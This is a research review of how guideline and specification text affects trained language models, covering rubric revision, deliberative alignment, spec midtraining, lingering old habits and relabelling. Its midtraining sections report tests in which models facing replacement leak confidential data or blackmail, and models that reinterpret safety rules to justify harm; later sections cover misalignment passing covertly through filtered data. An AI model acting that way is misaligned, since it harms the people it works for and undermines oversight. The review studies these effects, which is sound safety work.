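In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic compared specific principles with a general one. They found that their largest models could learn to be harmless assistants with no stated interest in power from a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. A developer may get broadly similar behaviour from very different texts, but the comparison doesn't show what happens when the same instruction is worded differently.

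More recent work has tried to establish what makes a rubric suitable for training. At Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, Mehta and colleagues had experts test each criterion before use. The expert graded a response by hand and checked that the AI grader gave the same verdict, then edited the response to reverse the correct verdict and checked that the grader's verdict changed too. One criterion required the model to "avoid alliteration" in a poem, and the grader wrongly counted "his heart" as alliteration. It gave the right verdicts once the criterion defined alliteration in the poetic sense, as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

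After training on about 900 prompts with such rubrics, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9%. This is good evidence that a model can learn from the rubrics, though it comes from one training run. We can infer little from it about the value of careful wording, because nobody trained a second model on the rubrics from before the experts corrected them.

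### Rubrics that change during training

A criterion can stop being useful while its text stays the same, for instance once every response meets it. Shan and Shao describe a related problem, in which a criterion's effective meaning drifts as the model's responses change or as the model learns to satisfy only the literal wording. They suggest tracking this by scoring a fixed set of responses throughout training and checking whether the scores still correlate with the original ones. But a grader that never changes should give those responses nearly the same scores each time, so this test would mainly detect changes in the grader and would miss drift caused by new kinds of response.

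AMARIS and MetaRubric revise the rubric during the run. In AMARIS, one language model analyses the responses from each training step for signs of trouble, such as a shortcut that earns reward without improving quality. Another model then revises the rubric, using records of earlier problems and edits. It can reword, add, delete, merge, split or reweight criteria. A model trained this way has no single guideline version, since the rubric can change at each of up to 400 steps.

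To test whether continual revision mattered, Wu and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each under a different arrangement but with the same data and amount of training.

| Rubric during training | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Medicine (HealthBench) | Writing (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version throughout | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised, without records of earlier steps | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
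| Final version throughout | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised, with records | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Using the final rubric from the start achieved at least 87% of the improvement on each of the three tests, so most of the benefit came from better criteria rather than from changing them along the way. In the main experiment, repeated tests of a single trained model varied by about one point, which is more than the gap between the last two rows. Wu and colleagues do not report how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

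MetaRubric led to the opposite conclusion. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails, and it rewrites unclear criteria. In Fan and Yoon's example, a response could meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" by noting that medical guidelines differ between regions, so the criterion should read "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a revision only if it brings the grader's judgments closer to those of a panel of reference graders and a separate check shows that the original requirement is intact.

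On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO with a fixed grader, and 13.0 after training with MetaRubric. When Fan and Yoon trained a new copy with the final rubric from the start, it scored only 9.0. They suggest that criteria written for a model's late errors may be less useful early in training.

The contrast with AMARIS may have other causes. The AMARIS comparison used one rubric for all questions, while MetaRubric adapts a separate rubric for each. Fan and Yoon also trained each version only once, so chance could explain part of the difference.

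MetaRubric comes closest to a test of wording alone, because its revisions are supposed to clarify a requirement without changing it. Fan and Yoon trained versions of Qwen3-4B while freezing the criteria's text, the criteria's weights, or both. Freezing both lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points. Freezing the text lowered that score more than freezing the weights did, but the reverse was true on a test about dental X-rays.

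This suggests that clearer wording can improve a trained model, but the evidence is thin. Freezing the text also froze labels the system uses to group criteria when setting their weights. The average HealthBench criterion grew from 41 to 46 words over training, and some of the added detail may have changed what it required, despite the check. Fan and Yoon did not train separate models on two paraphrases of the same rubric, and neither did AMARIS or ComplexConstraints. Without that experiment, the drop in graders' agreement from 0.89 to 0.40 can't be used to predict how much a model's behaviour would change.

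## What happens when the model is trained on the text of its specification?

Deliberative alignment trains a model on the text of its specification and teaches it to reason from that text before answering. A newer method, model spec midtraining, trains the model on documents about its specification before fine-tuning.

### Learning to reason from the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. To teach the medical rule this way, a developer would put it in a reasoning model's system prompt and ask the question about dizziness. The model might write in its reasoning that it may give information but not a definitive diagnosis, then answer. Another model with access to the rule would filter out bad answers. The developer would then delete the rule from the prompts and fine-tune on many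 such examples of questions, reasoning and answers, so that the model learned to recall the rule without seeing it. Finally, a reward model with access to the rules would score new answers during reinforcement learning.

An edit to the rule takes full effect in the model only after the developer generates new examples and fine-tunes on them. If the developer updates only the reward model's copy of the rule, the model starts out reasoning from the old text while being rewarded under the new one.

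Two examples from Yuan and colleagues suggest how closely a model's reasoning can follow a policy's terms. They asked o3 the same technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance, once neutrally and once more bluntly. o3 answered the neutral version in full but refused the blunt one, reasoning that the user wanted instructions for using a weapon. This reasoning matches the old policy's focus on the request. GPT-5, trained under the safe-completion policy, declined to give details even for the neutral version because they would be "highly actionable". However, these are hand-picked cases, and the two models are very different.

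OpenAI also reports that o1, trained with deliberative alignment, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. However, o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the rules' text.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of training on a specification's text. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining, when a model learns from a vast amount of general text, and fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes varied documents that discuss the specification, and the model in training learns from them as it did from its pretraining text. The aim is to teach the model what the specification requires, and why, before fine-tuning it on example conversations.

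The researchers wrote two specs with the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the reason given was a liking for affordable, accessible things, and in the other it was a liking for things associated with American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about a different spec. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

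Those conversations fit either explanation, but the models generalised differently from them. The model with the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The model with the America spec gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. The results are averages over four training seeds. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

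Li and colleagues kept the starting model and the fine-tuning conversations the same and changed only the documents, so the documents probably caused the difference. No published company case, including OpenAI's safe-completion experiment, isolates the effect of the text as well.

The result has a simpler possible explanation, though. Documents that favour American products might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later learns about cheese. To check, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six base models and calculated the combined effect of the two stages:

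extra effect = (documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Each term measures how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose a model with neither kind of training prefers affordable items 40% of the time, the cheese conversations alone raise this to 45%, and the documents alone raise it to 55%. If the effects added up, a model with both would reach 60%. If it reaches 75%, the extra effect is 15 percentage points, or 0.15.

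| Base model | Affordability | Pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | 0.16* |
| Gemma | 0.12* | 0.04* |
| OLMo | −0.01 | 0.09* |
| Qwen | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20* | 0.01 |
| Granite | 0.08* | 0.06* |

*The 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

Only Gemma and Granite showed an extra effect for both values, and one of Gemma's effects was marginal. Baines and colleagues trained each version once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so chance or differences in method may explain some of the inconsistency. The reasons in a spec can steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a developer can't count on this with a different model.

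### From cheese to self-preservation

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, very different from the test.

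The table shows how often the models misbehaved. Baines and colleagues later tested the released models again, and their results are in brackets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

Baines and colleagues repeated the midtraining experiment with their own training runs and got 6% and 11%, so this result is better established than the cheese result. The method in the middle row reproduces only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning that follows, so the comparison does not show that midtraining beats the full method.

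Both models are small by current standards, AI models wrote the documents, and the test scenarios are fictional. The advantage of midtraining also shrinks as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. Li and colleagues kept the amount of midtraining fixed and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained no reasoning, but only 10 times fewer when they did. With 80,000 examples that contained reasoning, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved, with or without midtraining. Midtraining may add little once a developer has plenty of good examples, or the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

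Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method to a larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, using a list of desirable traits. Midtraining improved its behaviour on most of their alignment tests, but only after weeks of attempts that often damaged its other abilities. Early models could name the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A developer who checks whether a model knows a revised spec may therefore overestimate how much the revision has changed its behaviour.

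### Rules, reasons or more rules?

To find out what kind of text works best, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third, about as long as the second, added detailed subrules instead. They used the same amount of training data for each spec, which is a looser control than the identical conversations in the cheese experiment.

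Both additions reduced misalignment. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found that some models had reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. A hypothetical example is an agent that leaks documents about its replacement and cites its rule about preventing harm as the reason.

| Spec | Misuse of rules, Qwen2.5 | Misuse of rules, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
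| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The reasons helped considerably more on Qwen2.5 than on Qwen3, where misuse was already rare and the specs had little room to differ. The reasons may have helped because a model that has learned a rule's purpose is less likely to use the rule against that purpose. But the added text explained both why the rules existed and why they should be followed, so part of the benefit may have come from a stronger instruction to obey. Adding subrules also makes contradictions within a spec more likely.

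Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on example responses also worked better when the responses included reasons. At Anthropic, they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI agent could have reached its goal unethically but didn't. Misalignment on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the prompt before training, much as in deliberative alignment. Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3%. The agent behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it more often explained its choice in ethical terms.

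In another dataset, users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in view. Leaving out the rewriting step raised misalignment from about 1% to 19%. This closely links the spec's text to the model's behaviour, but some of the benefit may have come from a second draft being better than a first. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to compare rewriting with and without the constitution.

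### Does the effect survive reinforcement learning?

Midtraining comes early, so later stages may undo its effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests this with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The training documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). In that study, adding documents about well-behaved AI to a smaller model's pretraining data reduced its misalignment from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

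OpenAI trained one copy of its model on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems and a second copy on ones about badly behaved AI systems. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the copy trained on good conduct did best and the one trained on bad conduct did worst. In more realistic chats, these two usually scored about the same, and neither did worse than the copy that skipped the stage. When the three copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model.

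These experiments don't test spec midtraining, because the documents described how fictional AI systems behaved and did not teach the model its own spec. OpenAI lists knowledge of the spec as an option for future research. The results still show that an effect visible on questions close to the training documents can disappear in realistic use.

Anthropic's experiments come closer to testing a spec, and their results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI, and its rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents and fine-tuning persisted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so unlike OpenAI's, it pushed the model in the same direction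 as the documents. This may explain the different outcomes, although the documents and models also differed.

Baines and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as the training that follows midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. After midtraining on documents about the charter, the model learned the task from cases where both approaches lead to the same choice. The researchers then tested it on cases where they conflict. Midtraining raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points when the later training was supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

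Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that midtraining documents could limit how far bad behaviour spread from later supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But certain cues, such as telling the model it was in an isolated test environment, could make misbehaviour spike.

### When the examples contradict the text

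Example conversations can override training on a large amount of text. In the shipping experiment, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it in 90% of conflicting cases after supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 neutral examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the lowest price, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the two models still endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking them about their rules would not have revealed the change.

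Midtraining offered more protection in the self-preservation test. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time with midtraining and 65% without it. At 20%, the midtrained model misbehaved as often as one that had never learned the spec. Qwen3 reached that point only when 80% of the examples contradicted the spec.

Rules that appear in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples also have a weaker effect. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested them on the other two. Midtraining raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them. In a similar experiment with an invented programming language,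 fine-tuning on four of its rules made models less likely to use four others they had learned from documents. A developer who adds a rule to a spec should therefore also add examples of it.

### What if only the explanation changes?

Suppose a developer keeps the medical rule and its examples but changes the reason for the rule. The old reason is that the assistant cannot examine the user, and the new one is that only licensed professionals may give such advice. Both reasons support the same answer about dizziness, so annotators would probably label it the same way, and it would get the same reward under an unchanged rubric. The reasons differ when a user asks why a car engine is rattling. The old reason suggests caution because the assistant can't inspect the car either, but the new one doesn't apply if anyone may give an opinion on an engine.

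If the cheese result carries over, a model midtrained on the new text could answer the question about the car differently, even with identical fine-tuning data. A developer who compared only the labels, or tested only medical questions, would miss the change.

The size of such an effect is unknown. Li and colleagues compared sets of documents built around entirely different values. A real edit might change one explanation among hundreds, and none of these experiments tested a change that small. The effect would also depend on the training method. With deliberative alignment, a new explanation can influence fine-tuning only if the model uses it when generating examples. With midtraining, the developer has to write new documents that discuss the explanation and then repeat the later stages of training.

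Some explanatory text isn't meant to guide the model directly. The introduction to OpenAI's Model Spec discusses benefiting humanity, but OpenAI says this is the company's own goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. A model trained on documents about the whole spec might adopt that goal anyway. Developers who train on a spec's text therefore have reason to test edits to its introduction and explanations as well as to its rules.

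## Do old guidelines keep shaping later training runs?

After a developer replaces a guideline, the old one can still affect a later model through materials produced under it. These include labels, a reward model, a language model used as the starting point for a new one, and responses that an old model wrote.

Suppose annotators once had to fail any health answer that suggested a treatment, but the current medical rule treats "Stand up slowly" as good advice. The old comparisons still count against that advice, and nothing in them shows which rule applied. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that standard training gives old and new preferences equal weight and treats conflicts between them as noise.

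Deleting the old comparisons doesn't help if the developer keeps the reward model trained on them. According to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), one typical way to correct a model's behaviour is to retrain it under the same reward with different settings. That can change how strongly the model is optimised for the reward, but not which responses the reward model scores highly. If the reward model penalises "Stand up slowly", it will still do so whatever settings the developer chooses.

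A new model initialised from an old one inherits its learned behaviours, and the drift penalty in reinforcement learning can help preserve them.

Model-written responses are probably the hardest of these to trace. If an old model writes the example answers for a new one, the new model learns by imitation to avoid suggesting treatments. By then, the developer may have deleted the old guideline, labels and reward model, and the answers look like ordinary, cautious text.

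### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a habit that persisted from one model to the next. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

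Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

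The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. A reward with no bias for or against the words would do so in about half. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the score differences, so the figure is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its strength.

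OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model learns behaviour that is right in one context, such as research, and repeats it in another where it is wrong, such as a conversation involving private information.

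Mentions of goblins then entered the training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain a verbal tic, the tic becomes more common, and the model's responses become examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. After investigating further, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too.

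OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet mentions rose again.

A habit can persist after its reward is removed if later models imitate earlier models' answers. Suppose 1% of answers contain the habit and a training run multiplies its odds by 2.7, as a reward gap of 0.1 does when β = 0.1. The share rises to 2.7%. If the next model imitates those answers and receives the same reward, its share rises to 6.9%. If the developer then removes the reward but a third model imitates the second one's answers, the share stops growing but stays at about 6.9%.

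It is less certain that the fine-tuning data caused the rise in GPT-5.5. OpenAI started training that model before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. OpenAI also did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the creature examples.

OpenAI attributes the goblins to a reward signal, and no documented guideline edit was involved. But a reward based on a guideline could spread a habit in the same way. Suppose a developer's guidelines for a children's health service require every answer to recommend a doctor. The habit could spread to other products, enter the fine-tuning data, and remain after the developer withdraws the guideline. It would be harder to notice than the goblins because health answers often recommend a doctor anyway.

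### Can filtering remove an old habit?

OpenAI could search for goblins because it knew which word to look for. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, suggests such a search might not be enough.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed outputs that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher also made students misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

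Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could have the same effect. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects. An AI judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then trained a student model, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. In a further test, the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted its favourite animal. The table shows how much more often the students chose the animal than did students whose teacher was given no favourite.

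| Teacher's favourite | Paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Paraphrases of insults |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

Student models' preference for dolphins increased after training on sentences that called dolphins vicious bullies, so the meaning of the sentences can't explain the result. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the only manual checks of the paraphrases were a review of samples that the AI judges had flagged and a comparison of word frequencies.

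One explanation is that two models with different traits usually choose the same next word or number but occasionally differ, and a student that learns to match its teacher at those points may also acquire the teacher's trait. According to lecture notes from MIT, these weak correlations can add up over many examples, and they probably amplify tendencies the student already has rather than giving it new information.

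Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. In their experiments, subliminal learning was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

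Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way for traits to spread. In their experiments, which used 10,000 examples per dataset, it depended on LoRA, but traits can also pass to a student through full fine-tuning when the training uses far more examples and a suitable learning rate.

Traits can sometimes pass between model families too. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) examines datasets of concise answers from which other researchers had removed every explicit reference to a bias, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom. Training on these datasets still transferred the bias, and none of the filters those researchers tested reliably removed it.

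Jürß and Liò looked for traces in each dataset as a whole. They converted its answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, subtracted those for an unbiased model's answers, and searched for the 20 nearest topics. When they knew which model had written the data, at least one topic was related to the true bias in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. When they did not know, the figures were 57% and 11%. The answers GPT-4.1 wrote with a bias towards the UK were close to words such as "telly", "bloke" and "Mum".

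This method could help a developer find an unexpected habit, but it often identified only a general subject. Each test dataset had a single bias, and every answer in it came from a biased model, but an old guideline might affect only a small part of a mixed dataset.

Even the choice of which data to keep can pass on a trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for selecting from ordinary preference data. As Jürß and Liò describe it, the method keeps the pairs in which a biased model favours the winner more strongly than an unbiased one does. Training on these pairs transmits the bias. A developer who uses an old model or grader to decide which old labels to keep might therefore reintroduce its preferences.

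These experiments show that a dataset can pass a keyword search and still transmit a habit, though none of them involved an outdated annotation guideline and most of the traits were simple preferences. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it may work better than a keyword search. A developer could ask the old model health questions to find out whether its answers could carry the rule against suggesting treatments, but only if the developer's records show which model wrote each answer.

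### When the model is behind the text

A model can also break a current rule because the rule is too new. This is expected at OpenAI, which usually writes its Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models. A user can't distinguish this lag from the effect of an old guideline. If a model refuses to suggest standing up slowly, it may have learned the old rule from leftover data, or it may never have trained on examples of the new one. The developer would need to remove or correct data in the first case and add examples in the second.

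*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how closely its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times from 1 to 7, using the spec and a short rubric. A response counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7.

| Model | Responses that comply |
|---|---|
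| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The 15-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Thinking overstates how much better OpenAI has become at teaching its rules. The test uses the current spec, which changed after OpenAI trained the older models, so GPT-4o can lose points for breaking rules that did not exist at the time. OpenAI describes this effect as small. The gap is about 90 of the 596 conversations, so later edits could explain all of it only if they caused about that many of GPT-4o's failures. OpenAI could measure the effect directly by also grading each model against the spec in force when that model was trained.

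Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking, although a difference that small could be due to chance in a test of this size. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers, which may have raised its score. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often they occur in real use.

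### Relabelling old data

If old labels are the problem, the most direct remedy is to relabel the same responses under the new guidelines. Having people do this is expensive, and *The Realignment Problem* warns that annotators may find the new guidelines ambiguous, interpret them differently over time and become less consistent at scale.

In that paper, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) propose having an AI model judge the old pairs instead. Their method, TRACE, avoids the assumption that the old loser must be right whenever the old winner is now wrong. Here is how it would sort three pairs after the change in the medical rule:

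| Old winner | Old loser | Action under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible causes and recommends a doctor | States a diagnosis and suggests a treatment | Keep, because the winner still complies |
| Refuses to discuss health | Lists possible causes and suggests standing up slowly | Reverse, because only the loser complies |
| Refuses to discuss health | States a diagnosis and suggests a treatment | Train against both, or write a better answer |

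TRACE then fine-tunes the existing model on the second and third kinds of pair, and uses the first kind to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Sen Sharma and colleagues also put pairs in the "keep" group when both responses comply with the new rule. This may preserve an old preference that the new rule does not justify.

To test TRACE, the researchers wrote an old policy and a new one. The new policy replaced a ban on personal attacks with an instruction to give sharp, even confrontational criticism on request. It also required the model to refuse to discuss alternative medicine. They compared TRACE with retraining a model on the full set of changed labels and with a method that mainly suppressed unwanted responses.

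People preferred the fully retrained model's answers to TRACE's in 68.2% of comparisons on one dataset and 74.6% on the other. They preferred TRACE's answers to the suppression method's in 81.8% and 85.3%. When users disguised forbidden requests as fiction, the requests succeeded 11.3% of the time against the fully retrained models and 27.3% of the time against TRACE. Changing all the labels and retraining therefore gave the best results, but a program changed the labels, so the experiment gives little evidence about relabelling by people. The paper is also inconsistent about whether models were moved from the old policy to the new one or the other way round.

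Sorting the pairs seems to help. In a 2026 version of the work, Sen Sharma and colleagues report that 70.7% of responses from a small Llama model followed the new policy after TRACE, compared with 58.1% without the sorting step. An AI judge both sorted the data and scored the responses, so some of its mistakes could have counted in the method's favour.

### Dropping old labels or giving them less weight

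A developer who can't relabel old data can reduce its influence. Son and colleagues multiply the weight of each comparison by a constant, γ, for every time step that has passed since someone made it:

weight = γ^age

With γ = 0.95, a comparison ten steps old has 60% of the weight of a new one, and one fifty steps old has 8%. The researchers simulated a guideline change by taking older labels from one reward model and newer labels from another, then tested how often the trained model chose the response preferred under the newer labels.

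Weighting labels by age raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points over weighting them equally. The gain was largest when the change was recent and had reversed nearly all the labels. When the change had reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, ordinary training did about as well. Giving less weight to old labels did no harm when nothing had changed.

Few guideline revisions would reverse 70% of a developer's labels, but a revised medical rule might reverse nearly all the labels on answers that suggest a treatment and leave those on mathematics and poetry unchanged. Weighting labels by age alone would also reduce the weight of the old mathematics labels, which are still correct. A developer that knows which questions the revision affects could reduce the weight of only the old labels on those questions, although Son and colleagues did not test this.

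The comparison between weighting old data and dropping it used only a small artificial problem. Both methods reached similar accuracy, but dropping took more training steps, probably because it also discards useful information in the old data. In another experiment, adding the time of each label to the prompt, so that the model could learn which preferences were current, made no meaningful difference. Recording the date of a label is therefore not enough if the training method doesn't use it well.

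Choosing a few old comparisons to keep is also difficult because a selection made at the start of a run may suit the model less well later on. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranked 4,134 comparisons by how useful they were for training at three points in a run, and the correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5. A comparison can also rank highly while following an outdated rule, because the ranking measures only usefulness for learning.

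### Filtering, retraining and prompting

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. It has not published results on how well the filter worked. A word filter can also remove good examples, since most mentions of frogs in GPT-5.5's data were legitimate. And it can leave the underlying tendency in place. Jürß and Liò cite an experiment on AI agents in which misbehaviour increased even after every harmful action was removed from the training examples.

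Another option is to train the finished model further on better examples. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately made harmful, which tests the method more severely than an outdated guideline would. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), further training brought one version of GPT-4.1 almost back to the level of harmfulness it had before it was altered. But the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, became more harmful after the corrective training in one of two tests.

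*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that most of the corrective training methods it tested had limited effect. Such training can also damage other abilities. In one case, a Llama 3.1 model's average score on general tasks fell from 77.5 to 55.8, while Gemma 2 models lost almost no ability. The amount of corrective data also matters. In *Selective Generalization*, mixing about 300 examples of good behaviour into a narrow fine-tuning dataset did not improve the model's general behaviour. Giving those examples more weight did, but the model then learned the narrow task less well.

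The quickest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. OpenAI chose this for GPT-5.5 in Codex because the model had begun training before the company understood the problem. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI twice instructed the model in the prompt never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI did not report how much this reduced creature mentions, but it published a command that lets users delete the instruction. The prompt only suppressed the habit, so a later model trained on answers GPT-5.5 gave without the instruction could pick it up.

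## How can a lab test and record a change of guidelines?

A developer that edits its guidelines can look for an effect in the labels and in the trained model. The labels are far cheaper to check. If the edit hasn't changed them, it shouldn't change a model that learns from the guidelines only through labels.

### Labelling the same responses under both versions

A double-labelled set contains responses that annotators have judged under both the old and the new guidelines. The developer should randomly assign each annotator to one version, because people who have read both may apply the old one out of habit when labelling under the new one. Both groups should also work during the same weeks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that annotators' judgments may shift with their working conditions, such as long exposure to distressing material,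 and that colleagues who share those conditions may shift together. They have not tested this hypothesis, but labelling at the same time guards against this effect and anything else that changes from month to month.

Some labels would change even if the guidelines stayed the same, so a third group should repeat the old version. The results for 1,000 responses might look like this (the figures are invented):

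| Comparison | Pass became fail | Fail became pass | Net change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, then old version again | 48 | 52 | −0.4 points |
| Old version, then new version | 90 | 50 | +4.0 points |

Under the new guidelines, 14% of the labels changed, but 10% changed without them, so attributing the full 14% to the guidelines would be misleading. The net change, a rise of four points, is more informative. Its margin of error is about 2.3 points, so it is probably not due to chance in individual labels.

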